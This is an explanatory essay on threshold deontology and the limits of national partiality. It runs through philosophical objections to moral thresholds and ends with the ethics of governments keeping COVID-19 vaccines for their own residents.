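# Threshold deontology and the limits of national partiality under catastrophic risk

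## What threshold deontology says and how it bears on favouring one's own nation

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but that the prohibition lapses once enough is at stake. In deontological theories, the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. In consequentialism, the rival family of theories, the right act is the one that leaves the world in the best state. A threshold deontologist reasons about duties and rights in ordinary life and turns to results in a catastrophe.

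Philosophers have developed threshold deontology mostly through cases about individuals, such as an interrogator who could find a hidden nuclear bomb by torturing an innocent person. Governments face similar choices. They routinely put their own citizens first, and some of what they do to benefit those citizens endangers people elsewhere.

### Constraints, permissions and special obligations

A constraint is a moral bar on a kind of act that holds even when the act would produce more good. For example, a shopkeeper may not short-change a wealthy customer to give the money to a poor one, even if it would do more good there. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, list lying, killing the innocent and torture as typical of the acts that constraints forbid. Constraints govern each person's own conduct. Suppose a woman can stop someone else from killing two innocent people only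 by killing one herself. A deontologist who accepts a strict constraint against killing would tell her to refrain, while a consequentialist who thinks killing is bad would tell her to go ahead, because one killing is fewer than two.

A moral permission, also called an option or a prerogative, allows someone to do less than the best, for instance by favouring themselves or their own people. Piers Rawling's example in *Deontology* is a weekend spent lazing around. Spending it on good deeds would be admirable but is not a duty. Simple consequentialism includes no such permissions, so it implies that an idle weekend is wrong whenever a more useful one was available.

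Special obligations are duties that people owe to particular others because of some relation to them. Someone who has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday should do so, even if another neighbour turns out to need the help slightly more. Rawling points out that a constraint protects everybody from a certain kind of harm, while a special obligation protects only particular people, such as a friend or someone who received a promise.

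National partiality means giving the interests of one's compatriots more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. It can rest on a permission or on a special obligation. A citizen who gives to the local food bank instead of to famine relief abroad is relying on a permission. A finance minister who spends tax revenue on domestic hospitals will usually make the stronger claim that the government owes this to the people it taxes.

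In *The Limits of National Partiality*, Jeff McMahan examines the claim that members of a nation may, and often must, give some priority to one another's interests over those of outsiders. By a nation he means a group that shares such things as a language, a history and a sense of belonging. Nations need not coincide with states, and a government's ties are to all its citizens, whatever their nation. National partiality seems incompatible with the equal worth of all persons. McMahan answers that one can accept equal worth while denying that it alone settles how to treat a person, because a relation between two people may give each a reason to favour the other that a stranger lacks. He places national ties somewhere between family ties, where almost everyone accepts partiality, and race, where most people condemn it. He also sets aside the view that a nation may do anything at all to outsiders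 for its own benefit, which he considers implausibly extreme.

### Between absolutism and consequentialism

Suppose an angry mob will kill many innocent people unless an official kills one innocent person to appease it. An absolutist, who believes that some constraints hold whatever the consequences, says that the official must refuse, however many the mob will kill. Traditional Roman Catholic moral theology likewise forbids intentionally killing the innocent, whatever the consequences, and Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A simple consequentialist compares the two death tolls and picks the smaller. Threshold deontologists agree with the absolutist unless the number of people the mob will kill is large enough.

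In *Deontological Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore illustrate this with torture. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, an interrogator may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. They consider six replies that deontologists have given to such catastrophes and find only absolutism and threshold deontology very plausible.

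The view has a simple form. Let H be the harm that breaking a constraint would avert, and T the threshold. Then:

*Breaking the constraint is permissible only if H ≥ T.*

An absolutist in effect sets T at infinity. A simple consequentialist doesn't use T and asks only whether H is greater than the harm the act would do. Similarly, Rawling says that the reason against killing an innocent person is infinitely strong for an absolutist, while for a threshold deontologist it is finite, though stronger than the value of the life alone would warrant.

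Reaching the threshold T is necessary to justify the killing, but not sufficient. If the official could disperse the mob without killing anyone, no number of threatened lives would excuse the killing, so the standard examples stipulate that there is no alternative. Rawling allows that past the threshold the act may be either merely permissible or a duty. There is no agreed value for T, and critics of the view emphasise this.

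T may be the same for every wrong, or it may rise with the gravity of the wrong. In this sliding version, the condition becomes H ≥ T(w), where w is the gravity of the wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, gives two cases that strongly support the sliding version. In one, somebody can save four lives by kicking a man in the shin. In the other, a surgeon can save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, again a net gain of four lives. The kick seems permissible and the surgery does not, and no fixed T is consistent with both judgments. Thomson leaves open whether any gain could be large enough to justify the surgery, so a sliding threshold may still prohibit the gravest wrongs absolutely.

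On her account, a wrong is graver the worse off it leaves the person who suffers it. She imagines a man with a strange disease for whom a kick in the shin is fatal. Kicking him is physically the same as kicking anyone else, but it requires the justification that a killing would. The same reasoning applies to governments, whose gravest acts can seem routine. Approving a laboratory's budget is mild in itself, but how grave a wrong it might be depends on what happens to the people who bear the danger.

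The choice between the two versions matters a lot for large policies. If T is fixed at a thousand lives, a government facing a threat to a million has passed the threshold and may decide by comparing outcomes alone. With a sliding threshold, the same threat might be large enough to justify breaking a trade agreement but far too small to justify exposing half a continent to lethal danger.

### Infringing a constraint without violating it

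Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a claim gives us a term for permissibly acting against a constraint. A claim is a right that someone holds against another person. To infringe a claim is to fail to give its holder what it entitles them to, and to violate it is to do so when one ought not to have. An absolutist about claims believes that every infringement is a violation. For a threshold deontologist, an infringement that meets the condition above can be permissible, and therefore not a violation.

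The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a starving man who eats someone else's pie. His need may well justify eating it, but he should still apologise afterwards and pay for the pie if he can, because the owner still has a right to it even when the man's hunger outweighs that right. Thomson adds that, if there is time, a person about to infringe a claim should first ask its holder to waive it.

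These leftover duties are hard to fulfil for a state whose policy puts foreigners at risk of a global catastrophe, because compensation requires survivors on both sides. If the catastrophe would kill most people alive, a state that believes its policy is justified can fulfil them only in advance, by seeking the agreement of those it endangers or by spending more of its own resources on making the policy safer.

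### Two thresholds that pull in opposite directions

Most discussion of thresholds is about constraints, and specifically about when a disaster is bad enough to allow an act that is normally wrong. Alexander and Moore note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is equally plausible to put thresholds on permissions. Someone enjoying a lazy weekend may ignore a charity's appeal for volunteers, but she may not stay on the sofa while the house next door burns with a family inside. She is then no longer permitted to please herself, even though she has harmed nobody.

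Both kinds of threshold apply to a state that is racing to build a dangerous technology, and they have opposite implications for it. While the race does little harm to foreigners, the state may put its citizens first, pursuing their prosperity or security without asking whether the same effort would do more good abroad. If the race exposes foreigners to a large enough risk, that permission ends, and the state must give up the advantage it was seeking. A special obligation to citizens does not obviously change this result, because a threshold deontologist has no reason to treat that duty as the only one without a threshold.

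The constraint against imposing grave risks on people who have not agreed to them normally counts against racing. But a government may believe that a hostile rival will dominate or destroy its population unless it wins the race. If that threat is large enough, the constraint gives way, and the state may impose risks on third parties that would otherwise be wrong. A low threshold therefore gives the state more freedom when it applies to a constraint like this one, but less when it applies to a permission, because the permission ends sooner.

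The amounts of harm at stake also differ. The permission ends when racing threatens to cause enough harm, while the constraint is overridden when racing would avert enough harm. It would be natural to set the first threshold lower, because a state that loses a permission only has to forgo a benefit, while a state that overrides a constraint endangers other people. A government can be past both thresholds at once if its policy is very dangerous to outsiders and also the only protection against something terrible. The theory gives less guidance in that case. According to Alexander and Moore, it is uncertain whether someone past a threshold should then calculate as a plain consequentialist would or keep giving extra weight to what they themselves do.

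A government also cannot justify imposing a grave risk just because its rival would impose a larger one, unless the difference between the two reaches the threshold. If a constraint forbids killing one person to prevent somebody else from killing two, it equally forbids imposing a grave risk to prevent another state from imposing a somewhat larger one.

Some deontologists would doubt that the constraint covers a race. One tradition forbids intentionally killing the innocent but holds that good enough consequences can justify an act that only risks their deaths. A racing government does not intend a catastrophe. Another tradition forbids using people as means without their consent, and the victims of an accident with a new technology are not used as means. On either theory, the case against racing would have to rest more heavily on the limits of permission or on ordinary weighing of harms.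 A deontologist who thinks the constraint covers any killing an agent causes, intended or not, can more easily explain why the people at risk can object.

### How much, whose and how likely

The claim that "too much is at stake" involves three separate questions: how large a loss must be to cross a threshold, whose losses count towards the total, and how probable those losses must be. A race between states to build advanced AI raises all three, because the feared catastrophe could affect everyone alive, while each government races mainly on behalf of its own citizens. Nobody knows how probable that catastrophe is, and estimates differ widely.

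The questions are easy to confuse because a single sentence can assume answers to all of them. Someone who says that a one per cent chance of human extinction is too great a risk to take for national advantage assumes that extinction is past the threshold, that foreign deaths count in full and that a one per cent chance is enough. An opponent could accept any two of these assumptions and reject the third.

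T is how large the loss must be, and H depends on whose losses count. National partiality can therefore change whether an act is permissible without changing T. Suppose the threshold for some wrong is 1,000 lives, and committing it would save 400 citizens and 300 foreigners. If every life counts equally, the total is 700 and the act is impermissible, but a government that counts each citizen twice gets 1,100 and goes ahead. The same double counting means that foreign losses must be larger to end the government's permission to favour citizens, because they weigh less against domestic gains.

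Whether a state may use such weights could depend on what it is doing. David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, separates harming from helping. He argues that a state may favour its own members when it gives aid, but must be strictly impartial about violating the basic rights of foreigners, even for large benefits at home. On his account, the weights do not apply when the policy itself violates those rights. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* defends a different limit, on which shared nationality gives reasons for partiality only in particular contexts or for particular goods. A government might then be justified in favouring citizens when it pays pensions, but not when it decides who lives and who dies.

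The formula does not cover uncertain harms, because H was a harm that would certainly occur. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has an expected harm, size multiplied by probability, of 1,000 deaths. One deontologist might let that override a constraint exactly as 1,000 certain deaths would, while another might say that a probability that low cannot justify a wrong, however large the expected harm.

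It is also sometimes uncertain whether an act will infringe a constraint. Alexander and Moore describe a mining blast that has some chance of throwing a man into the path of a runaway trolley, where his body would stop it from killing five others. Pushing him would be wrong on most deontological views, but it is unclear what those views imply about lighting the fuse. In that example, either the death and the rescue both happen or neither does. A state in a race must separately estimate how likely its own programme is to cause a catastrophe and how likely holding back is to let a rival cause one.

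## Killing one bystander to save a city

Christa Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a man called Janik who learns that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone living between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only by removing a detonator that the plotters have put inside an innocent bystander, which would kill the bystander. On the West Coast, a surgeon called Leona faces the same choice as the surgeon in Thomson's example. She could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs.

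Absolutists forbid both killings and simple consequentialists require both, but many people would forbid Leona's and allow Janik's. Threshold deontology can accommodate both judgments, because five lives can be below the threshold and millions above it. But the two cases hardly narrow down the threshold T, which could be anything from just above five to several million. Thomas Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one. Larry Alexander, a critic of threshold deontology, uses a hundred lives as the threshold for torture for the sake of argument. Neither explains why the threshold should be his number rather than one slightly higher or lower.

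### Why any number looks arbitrary

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis imagines that terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless he murders someone. He calls murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and that the murder becomes right somewhere before Act 400. Ellis argues that she then seems committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

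- At some number n, the murder stops being wrong.
- Nobody can specify n in a way that isn't arbitrary.
- n marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis thinks nobody can justify a particular n because the two things being weighed have no common measure. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its results, so no quantity of results corresponds to it. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People will disagree about how much speeding the emergency excuses, but unlike in the hijacking, they know what kind of consideration would settle the disagreement, because speed limits exist to prevent deaths and injuries and the driver is also trying to save a life.

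Some deontologists say a wise person would consider everything and exercise judgment. Ellis dismisses this as little more than bluff, because judgment requires considerations to weigh and the deontologist has not supplied any. Other deontologists say there is a correct threshold but we don't know it. Ellis replies that it's hard to imagine what anyone could learn about saving 27 people, rather than 26, that would reveal it.

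The most popular reply appeals to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one, yet some men are clearly bald. Perhaps murder likewise becomes gradually less wrong as the number saved goes up, with no last wrong act in the series. Ellis is willing to grant this, and even adds a case between Act 56 and Act 57, in which the murder saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he answers that the range is still arbitrary. Any exact line between red and orange would be arbitrary, but everyone accepts roughly where it belongs. A deontologist who says that the change happens roughly between 50 and 60 has to explain why it doesn't happen between 7 and 20. Ellis is right that vagueness explains how the change could be gradual, but not why it comes where it does. Thresholds for permissions, such as the permission to keep scarce vaccines for residents, face the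 same difficulty.

Michael Moore replies to a related complaint from Alexander, who considers thresholds an ad hoc addition to deontology, made only to escape devastating counterexamples. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, Moore argues that the more stringent duty prevails on both sides of the threshold. Below it, in a case like Leona's, that is the duty not to kill, and above it, in a case like Janik's, it is the duty to save. The deontologist therefore doesn't need to add anything to her theory when the numbers become large.

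This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. It also weakens Ellis's argument from incommensurability, since a deontologist who explains Leona's case this way is already comparing the two duties. But Moore accepts that the account needs a definition of stringency that doesn't assume the verdicts stringency is supposed to explain. If the only sign that one duty is more stringent is that it overrides the other, nobody can use the account to work out whether it does so at 50 or at 5,000.

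Ellis proposes modeling moral requirements on the law. Legislators who wanted an exception to the law against murder would use the law's aims to find a reasonable range, then pick an arbitrary point within it. People accept this kind of arbitrariness in tax codes and speed limits. The approach might suit a government, which has to write down limits anyway. But it gives up the deontologist's starting point, that murder is wrong simply because of what it is.

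### Asking people where the threshold is

In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), Tyler Cook replaces the single threshold with a range, which he thinks common sense can supply. Suppose the range is 50 to 100 lives. Murdering one person to save others is then forbidden if it would save fewer than 50, optional if it would save between 50 and 100, and a duty if it would save more than 100. The range starts where people's intuitions, on average, become uncertain and ends where they become clear again. Cook does not consider this procedure arbitrary, because he takes threshold deontology to be a systematic statement of common-sense morality.

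Ellis had already rejected appeals to agreement because he thought a person must be able to judge the morality of his own group. If everyone settled on a threshold of 50 and nobody could say why, he would regard the agreement as a mystery, not as evidence. Cook answers that the group can revise its judgments as its members reflect and argue. That's reasonable, but the members would need reasons to revise their judgments, and Ellis says those reasons are missing.

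Cook also excludes committed absolutists and act-consequentialists from his sample because their intuitions are contrary to common sense, which removes the people most likely to move the average. He lets each culture have its own thresholds, so his procedure could give two answers when officials in one country make a decision that may kill people in another. He does not explain which would apply.

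Cook had no survey data, but psychologists have run experiments that bear on his proposal. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, gave people dilemmas in which the number saved per person killed varied, for example from five to 500. In one experiment some participants answered while doing a demanding mental task, and in two others some had to answer quickly. More people accepted the killing when it saved many, and the mental task and time pressure affected their answers only at lower ratios. It seems that people can accept killing one to save 500 without the laborious reasoning they need to accept killing one to save five.

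*Beyond Killing One to Save Five* (Ryazanov, Wang, Nelkin and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies. People's judgments varied with the ratio of lives saved to lives ended, and a follow-up study indicated that the ratio mattered rather than the difference between the two numbers. In the remaining studies, either the harm or the rescue was uncertain. Participants treated a chance of killing a larger group much like the certain killing of a smaller one, in line with expected harm, but their judgments departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain. The researchers concluded that ordinary moral judgment is consistent with threshold deontology.

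The experiments are evidence that many people hold roughly this view, but much weaker evidence about where T is. Approval could rise smoothly across a group because each person has a sharp threshold in a different place, or because people have no threshold and become more comfortable as the numbers grow. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to take each participant through a long series like Ellis's, asking separately whether the killing is permissible and whether it is required. The experiments' ratios of five or 500 to one are also far below Janik's millions.

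The finding about ratios may matter more than any particular value of T. If saving 50 lives justifies killing one person, a threshold that depends on the ratio would require saving 50,000 to justify killing a thousand. Saving many people would then do little to justify a policy that also endangers many.

### Pulling one more person into danger

Alexander's objection is different and applies even if everyone agrees on the threshold. Cook describes several of Alexander's cases, all of which assume that torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives. In one, a terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages. The police could make him talk by torturing his mother, who had no part in the plot, but only 99 lives are at stake. So they lure a man in a wheelchair close enough to the bomb that he too will die if it explodes, which brings the total to 100 and makes the torture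 permissible. The terrorist gives in, and everyone survives. The man had already been near enough to risk injury from the blast, so luring him closer may even have made him safer.

Janik could use the same trick. If T is 1,000 and the bomb threatens 999 people, he could wave a passing cyclist into the blast area, and it would then be permissible for him to kill the bystander.

Cook replies that it was wrong to lure the man. The police used him as a means to torture somebody else, and saving 99 lives and preventing one probable injury is not enough to justify both wrongs, though saving a million lives might be. This answers the case of the scheming police officers, but Cook still grants that the torture is permissible once the man is there. If he had wheeled himself into range by accident, nobody would have wronged him, and the mother would still have lost her protection.

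It's better to assess the whole plan before the police begin. At that point 99 people will die if they do nothing, so the plan doesn't reach the threshold, and the police cannot strengthen their case by endangering someone whom they will then rescue. The accident is a harder case because 100 lives really are at stake. But if Moore is right, the reasons for and against the torture are almost equally strong at 99, so it isn't strange that one more life is enough for the reasons in favour to outweigh those against. An official who misjudged the number by one would have made a small moral mistake. Cook is less able to say this because, on his account, consequences below the threshold count towards reaching it but have no normative significance of their own, so the hundredth life makes a much larger moral difference.

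In another of Alexander's cases there are 100 hostages, and the police begin torturing the mother. The terrorist then reveals where one hostage is, which leaves 99. If the police must now stop, the torture has saved only one person, which could never have justified it. Cook thinks they should carry on, because the torture is a single process that will save 100 people. If the terrorist stops talking after releasing 50, the torture was never permissible.

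This has two awkward results. First, when only one hostage remains, the police are permitted to go on torturing the mother to save that one life, while officers elsewhere who face the same choice from the beginning are not permitted to start. Second, whether the first minute of torture was permissible depends on what the terrorist does later, which the police don't know. The threshold can guide them only if it applies to the number of lives they can expect to save. This uncertainty about how much good an act will do differs from uncertainty about whether the act is wrong at all, which arises when someone shoots a skier who may be innocent.

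Alexander also asks whom the police wrong if they torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister to save 100 hostages, when torturing one of them would have been permissible. If thresholds depend on ratios, the police wrong both siblings, because torturing two people would require 200 lives at stake and there is no basis for saying that the 100 lives justify torturing one sibling rather than the other.

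Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that evaluating acts one at a time also creates a problem for deontologists. Suppose that two prisoners are in pain and a guard can turn two dials. Turning the left dial adds one unit to Ann's pain and takes two away from Bob's. The right dial does the reverse. If it's wrong to harm one person in this way for a greater benefit to another, each turn is wrong. Yet turning both leaves each prisoner with one unit less pain, and neither has any reason to complain. Huemer considers consequentialism the most natural solution. A deontologist could instead evaluate the combined plan, as with the luring, but would then need an account of what makes several acts one plan. Without it, officials could describe a programme as a single act or a hundred separate ones, depending on which description made it permissible under the threshold.

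### Whether the view collapses into consequentialism

Saul Smilansky objects that a threshold deontologist is not really a deontologist. If punishing an innocent person is the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a major city, doing so may be the right decision, but Smilansky argues that nobody can make it *as a deontologist*. He thinks someone who gives priority to constraints in some cases and to consequences in others is a pluralist, and that calling her a deontologist hides how mixed ordinary morality is.

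Cook answers that the mixture is far from even. With a high threshold, a threshold deontologist agrees with an absolutist in almost every situation anyone will face. If it takes fifty deaths to justify one murder, the constraint has something like fifty times the weight of an ordinary concern with consequences. He also holds that infringing a constraint remains intrinsically wrong even when it is right overall. But he concedes that a view with low thresholds might deserve to be called pluralism, so the classification depends on how high the threshold is, which nobody has managed to settle. Accepting Smilansky's label wouldn't change whether Janik may kill the bystander.

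A more serious version of the worry comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In their encyclopedia entry on deontology, Alexander and Moore credit him with the point that a sliding threshold may permit and forbid exactly the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. A sliding threshold permits a wrong when the harm averted, H, is at least T(w). A consequentialist who gives extra weight to the wrong she would commit, counting it as a harm of size V(w), permits it when H ≥ V(w). If V(w) is set equal to T(w), the two agree about every case. For example, if T is fifty lives for a killing, she counts her own killing as fifty deaths.

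The extra weight must apply only to the agent's own killings. If every murder counted as fifty deaths, no matter who committed it, then murdering one person to stop two other murders would do harm equal to 50 deaths and prevent harm equal to 100, so the constraint would no longer forbid it. The consequentialist must therefore rank outcomes differently for different agents.

Philosophers disagree about which of the two views their equivalence would support. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that constraints fit more plausibly into a consequentialism with such agent-relative rankings than into the standard account of constraints. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that this move gives up what made consequentialism compelling, a picture of action on which only outcomes matter, so that killing and letting die are on a par. A consequentialist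 who counts her own killing fifty times over has abandoned that picture. Muñoz has the stronger argument. If the two theories always give the same verdicts, a consequentialist can adopt the deontologist's conclusions, but that doesn't show that the deontologist was a consequentialist all along.

The equivalence also depends on what H includes. Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook discusses, puts two limits on it. A beneficiary counts only if they have some minimum at stake, so no number of minor headaches can help justify a murder. At least one beneficiary must also stand to lose as much as the victim. Someone who adds up all harms, even if she gives heavy weight to those she causes herself, accepts neither limit.

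Cook rejects both. He points out that Brennan's rule forbids cutting off one person's arm to save a million other people's thumbs. But if a single arm were also in danger, the million thumbs would count. That is a strange result, but Cook's alternative also has a problem. He says a million headaches count for something, though probably not enough to justify a murder. If every headache adds the same small amount, some larger number of them would justify one.

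This disagreement matters for government policy. If small gains add up, a policy that makes 300 million citizens slightly richer could produce a total benefit large enough to override the constraint against exposing foreigners to lethal danger. Brennan's limits would prevent this, however many citizens gained, because none of them would be avoiding anything as bad as death.

### Chappell's paradox

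Critics have long found constraints puzzling even without thresholds. Nelson (2022), in *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints*, quotes Samuel Scheffler's remark that if violations are so objectionable, it seems very odd for morality to forbid acts that would minimise them. The usual answer is that some values should be honoured rather than promoted. A person who values human life doesn't have to produce as much of it as possible, but she must not kill. Nelson accepts that this complicates moral theory, but suggests that the subject may be complicated enough to need it.

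Richard Yetter Chappell has a newer argument that this answer doesn't meet. He presented it as a talk in 2022, *Preference and Prevention*, and published the paper in 2025. An earlier draft, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), gives the steps. Five people are each about to murder someone, and a sixth, the protagonist, could prevent all five murders by killing another innocent person. Chappell compares four outcomes:

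- Five Killings: the protagonist does nothing and the five murders go ahead.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: he kills one person and the five survive.
- Failed Prevention: he kills one person, but the five murders happen anyway.
- Six Killings: he kills one person for fun, and the five murders happen too.

If killing the one would be wrong, Chappell reasons, the protagonist should prefer not to do it, and so should onlookers. A deontologist must therefore prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once the protagonist has killed his victim, it matters enormously whether the other five live, so One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly better than Failed Prevention. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, because killing from a good motive is no worse than killing for fun. This gives a ranking, from best to worst:

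*Five Killings > One Killing to Prevent Five >> Failed Prevention ≥ Six Killings.*

The two ends of the ranking differ by one murder. Yet the gap in the middle is supposed to be vast, which for Chappell means larger than the difference that one murder makes. That is impossible, because a gap within the ranking can't be larger than the difference between its ends. He concludes that a deontologist has to treat the deaths of the five as fairly minor once the protagonist has acted, and so can't take killing as seriously as the constraint requires.

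Thresholds limit the paradox but don't remove it. Suppose that T is 100 and the protagonist could prevent 99 murders. The constraint still holds, so 99 killings must be preferable to one killing that prevents them. The gap in the middle is now 99 lives, but it can still be no larger than a difference of one murder. At 100 the killing becomes permissible and the argument no longer applies. The paradox is therefore worst just below the threshold, and a higher threshold makes it worse. This is awkward for Cook, who needs high thresholds to answer Smilansky.

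The most direct way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to reject the link between wrongness and preference. One commenter on the 2021 draft does this, holding that One Killing to Prevent Five contains more wrongdoing but is the better outcome, and that an onlooker may prefer it. Chappell agrees that this works, but asks why the protagonist should care about avoiding wrongness if everyone else rightly hopes he will commit the murder.

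A deontologist can answer that hoping for an outcome doesn't commit anyone to thinking that an agent may use his power to bring it about. A defendant's mother may hope that the jury acquits him while knowing that a juror who believes him guilty ought to convict. Likewise, the families of the five may hope that the protagonist kills someone without thinking that he is entitled to. But a deontologist who gives this answer can no longer say that constraints describe what everybody should want to happen. She also has to explain why it should matter so much to an agent, and so little to everyone else, that he not be the one who kills. Chappell's argument shows that a deontologist can't defend thresholds by pointing only to how bad killing is, though it doesn't refute them.

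### What the bystander is still owed

Alexander's last complaint is that if the bystander may be used to save 1,000 people but not 999, he seems to become an expendable resource when the number reaches 1,000. Johnson replies that the constraint still applies to Janik after that point, even though Janik may act against it.

Her evidence is a comparison of two people who can each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a very efficient charity. Janik, in a smaller version of his case, can save 10,001 people from a bomb by killing one bystander. Johnson supposes that each is required to act. People will admire Claudia if she gives the money gladly and feels proud of it, but they will be disturbed if Janik kills the bystander with the same enthusiasm. They expect him to hesitate and to mourn, and perhaps to commemorate the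 person he killed.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", Stephen de Wijze's term for what a person feels after knowingly doing something terrible that duty required. It includes guilt, shame and a kind of anguished pride, and it often calls for reparations. The philosopher Bernard Williams used "agent-regret" for the feeling of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Johnson finds this too weak for Janik, because he killed deliberately, and ordinary remorse too strong, because it implies that he should have done something else. De Wijze thinks that someone who feels tragic-remorse has done wrong in order to do right. Johnson denies that Janik does wrong at all, but says that he still compromised someone's dignity.

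A consequentialist could explain the same reactions differently. People who kill cheerfully are dangerous, so it is useful for everyone to find them disturbing. Johnson admits that her account of remorse does not by itself rule this out. Her account shows that a permitted killing can still be an infringement, but it does not show that there should be thresholds.

Johnson turns to dignity, the deontologist's usual ground for constraints. In her view, respecting people requires acknowledging them when a decision will affect their lives, as well as not lying to them or killing them. She thinks an absolutist is insincere if he claims to have considered the 10,001 people the bomb will kill, since no number of them could change what he does. To acknowledge people properly, he must have some point at which their fate would make a difference to his decision. Five patients don't reach that point for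 Leona because, as most deontologists believe, doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Johnson also borrows two terms from earlier debates. People are inviolable to the extent that others may not harm them, and unignorable to the extent that others may not let harm come to them. An absolutist makes the bystander more inviolable and the city's inhabitants less unignorable. This description is attractive because both sides of the conflict now concern dignity, and it partly answers Ellis's complaint that deontologists weigh things with no common measure.

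An absolutist can fairly reply, however, that the people in the city do affect what he does. He would spend his fortune and risk his own life to save them, and he refuses only to kill someone else. It isn't obvious that he ignores them by ruling out one way of helping. Even if Johnson is right, her argument requires only that some number be large enough, and a threshold of a billion lives would satisfy it. She doesn't expect a foundational theory to supply the number, and leaves it to reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

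Janik's duties after the killing are clearer than when he may kill. Cook and Johnson agree that he should feel regret and make amends, but only Cook attributes this to a wrong that persists. Cook adds that the killing remains permissible even if Janik feels nothing, so remorse can't be part of what justifies it. An official who rightly orders such a killing but feels no remorse has still failed to respect the victim.

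## Keeping scarce vaccines for residents during COVID-19

In 2021, governments with large stocks of COVID-19 vaccine could keep the doses for their own residents or send them to countries where more people were dying. Neither option involved killing anyone, whereas Janik can save the city only by killing someone. A government that kept the doses was relying on a permission to favour its own people, and ethicists disagreed about when that permission stopped applying.

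*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a limit that officials could measure. Under its Fair Priority for Residents framework, a government may keep only the doses it needs to hold deaths at a non-crisis level, and only while it also takes reasonable public health measures. A non-crisis level is the mortality of a bad influenza season. Once deaths are that low, the government must do its part to share vaccine with other countries.

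### How the flu standard works

Cécile Fabre, an Oxford political philosopher and one of the co-authors, explained the reasoning in the Carnegie Council podcast *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021). Residents get priority whether or not they are citizens, so the priority covers immigrants without legal status. The group measures the crisis by deaths because death is irreversible and the worst harm the disease can do. It also counts indirect deaths, such as those of cancer patients whom overwhelmed hospitals cannot treat.

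Under the condition about public health measures, a government may not keep vaccines just to spare its residents inconvenience. If masks, distancing and better air filtration would bring deaths down to the flu level, the government has to use those measures and release the doses. Fabre thinks these burdens are too light to justify leaving another country at crisis levels of mortality.

The rule can be written as a formula. Let M(d) be the daily deaths a country can expect if it keeps d doses and takes reasonable public health measures, and let F be the flu level. The government may keep the smallest number of doses for which:

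*M(d) ≤ F.*

Ezekiel Emanuel, the physician and bioethicist who led the group, gave figures for the United States in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Two, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021). Influenza kills 36,000 to 60,000 Americans a season, which he put at about 100 to 150 deaths a day. In January 2021, COVID-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day, so the government could keep every dose it was able to use. By late June the toll was a little under 300 a day. Suppose masks and distancing would have lowered it to 220, and another 20 million doses would have lowered it further to 150. The government could then have kept those 20 million doses but no more, even though further doses would have saved some American lives.

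The United States had more vaccine than willing recipients. According to Emanuel, vaccinations peaked in April at 3.34 million a day and later fell below 800,000, while 60 or 70 million doses sat unused. Unused doses don't reduce M(d), so the government had no claim to keep them even while deaths were above the flu level. Emanuel thought the government had been a bit slow to share them.

A government's permission to keep doses can also return when an epidemic worsens. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Four, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel*, recorded in December 2021, Emanuel said that American cases and deaths had reached a low in June before the Delta variant drove them up again. He saw no need to change the framework, which already depends on the facts of the epidemic. He applied the same framework to booster shots, but thought a government had a weaker case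 for keeping them than for keeping first doses, since most people under 55 had little to gain from a booster. He also told listeners not to refuse a booster for the sake of people abroad, because the dose would probably end up in a refrigerator in Atlanta and only the government could send it to a country like Peru.

### The earlier rule about transmission

Many of the same people had proposed a different limit a year earlier in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020). They argued that a government may keep only as much vaccine as it needs to hold the rate of transmission (Rt) below 1, when the rest could prevent substantial harm in countries that have been unable to do the same. Rt is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, so the outbreak shrinks when Rt is below 1. An extra dose at home then does much less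 good than in a country where the outbreak is still growing.

The group presented this as the most that any reasonable defender of national partiality could justify keeping, though such defenders could disagree about how much priority citizens should get.

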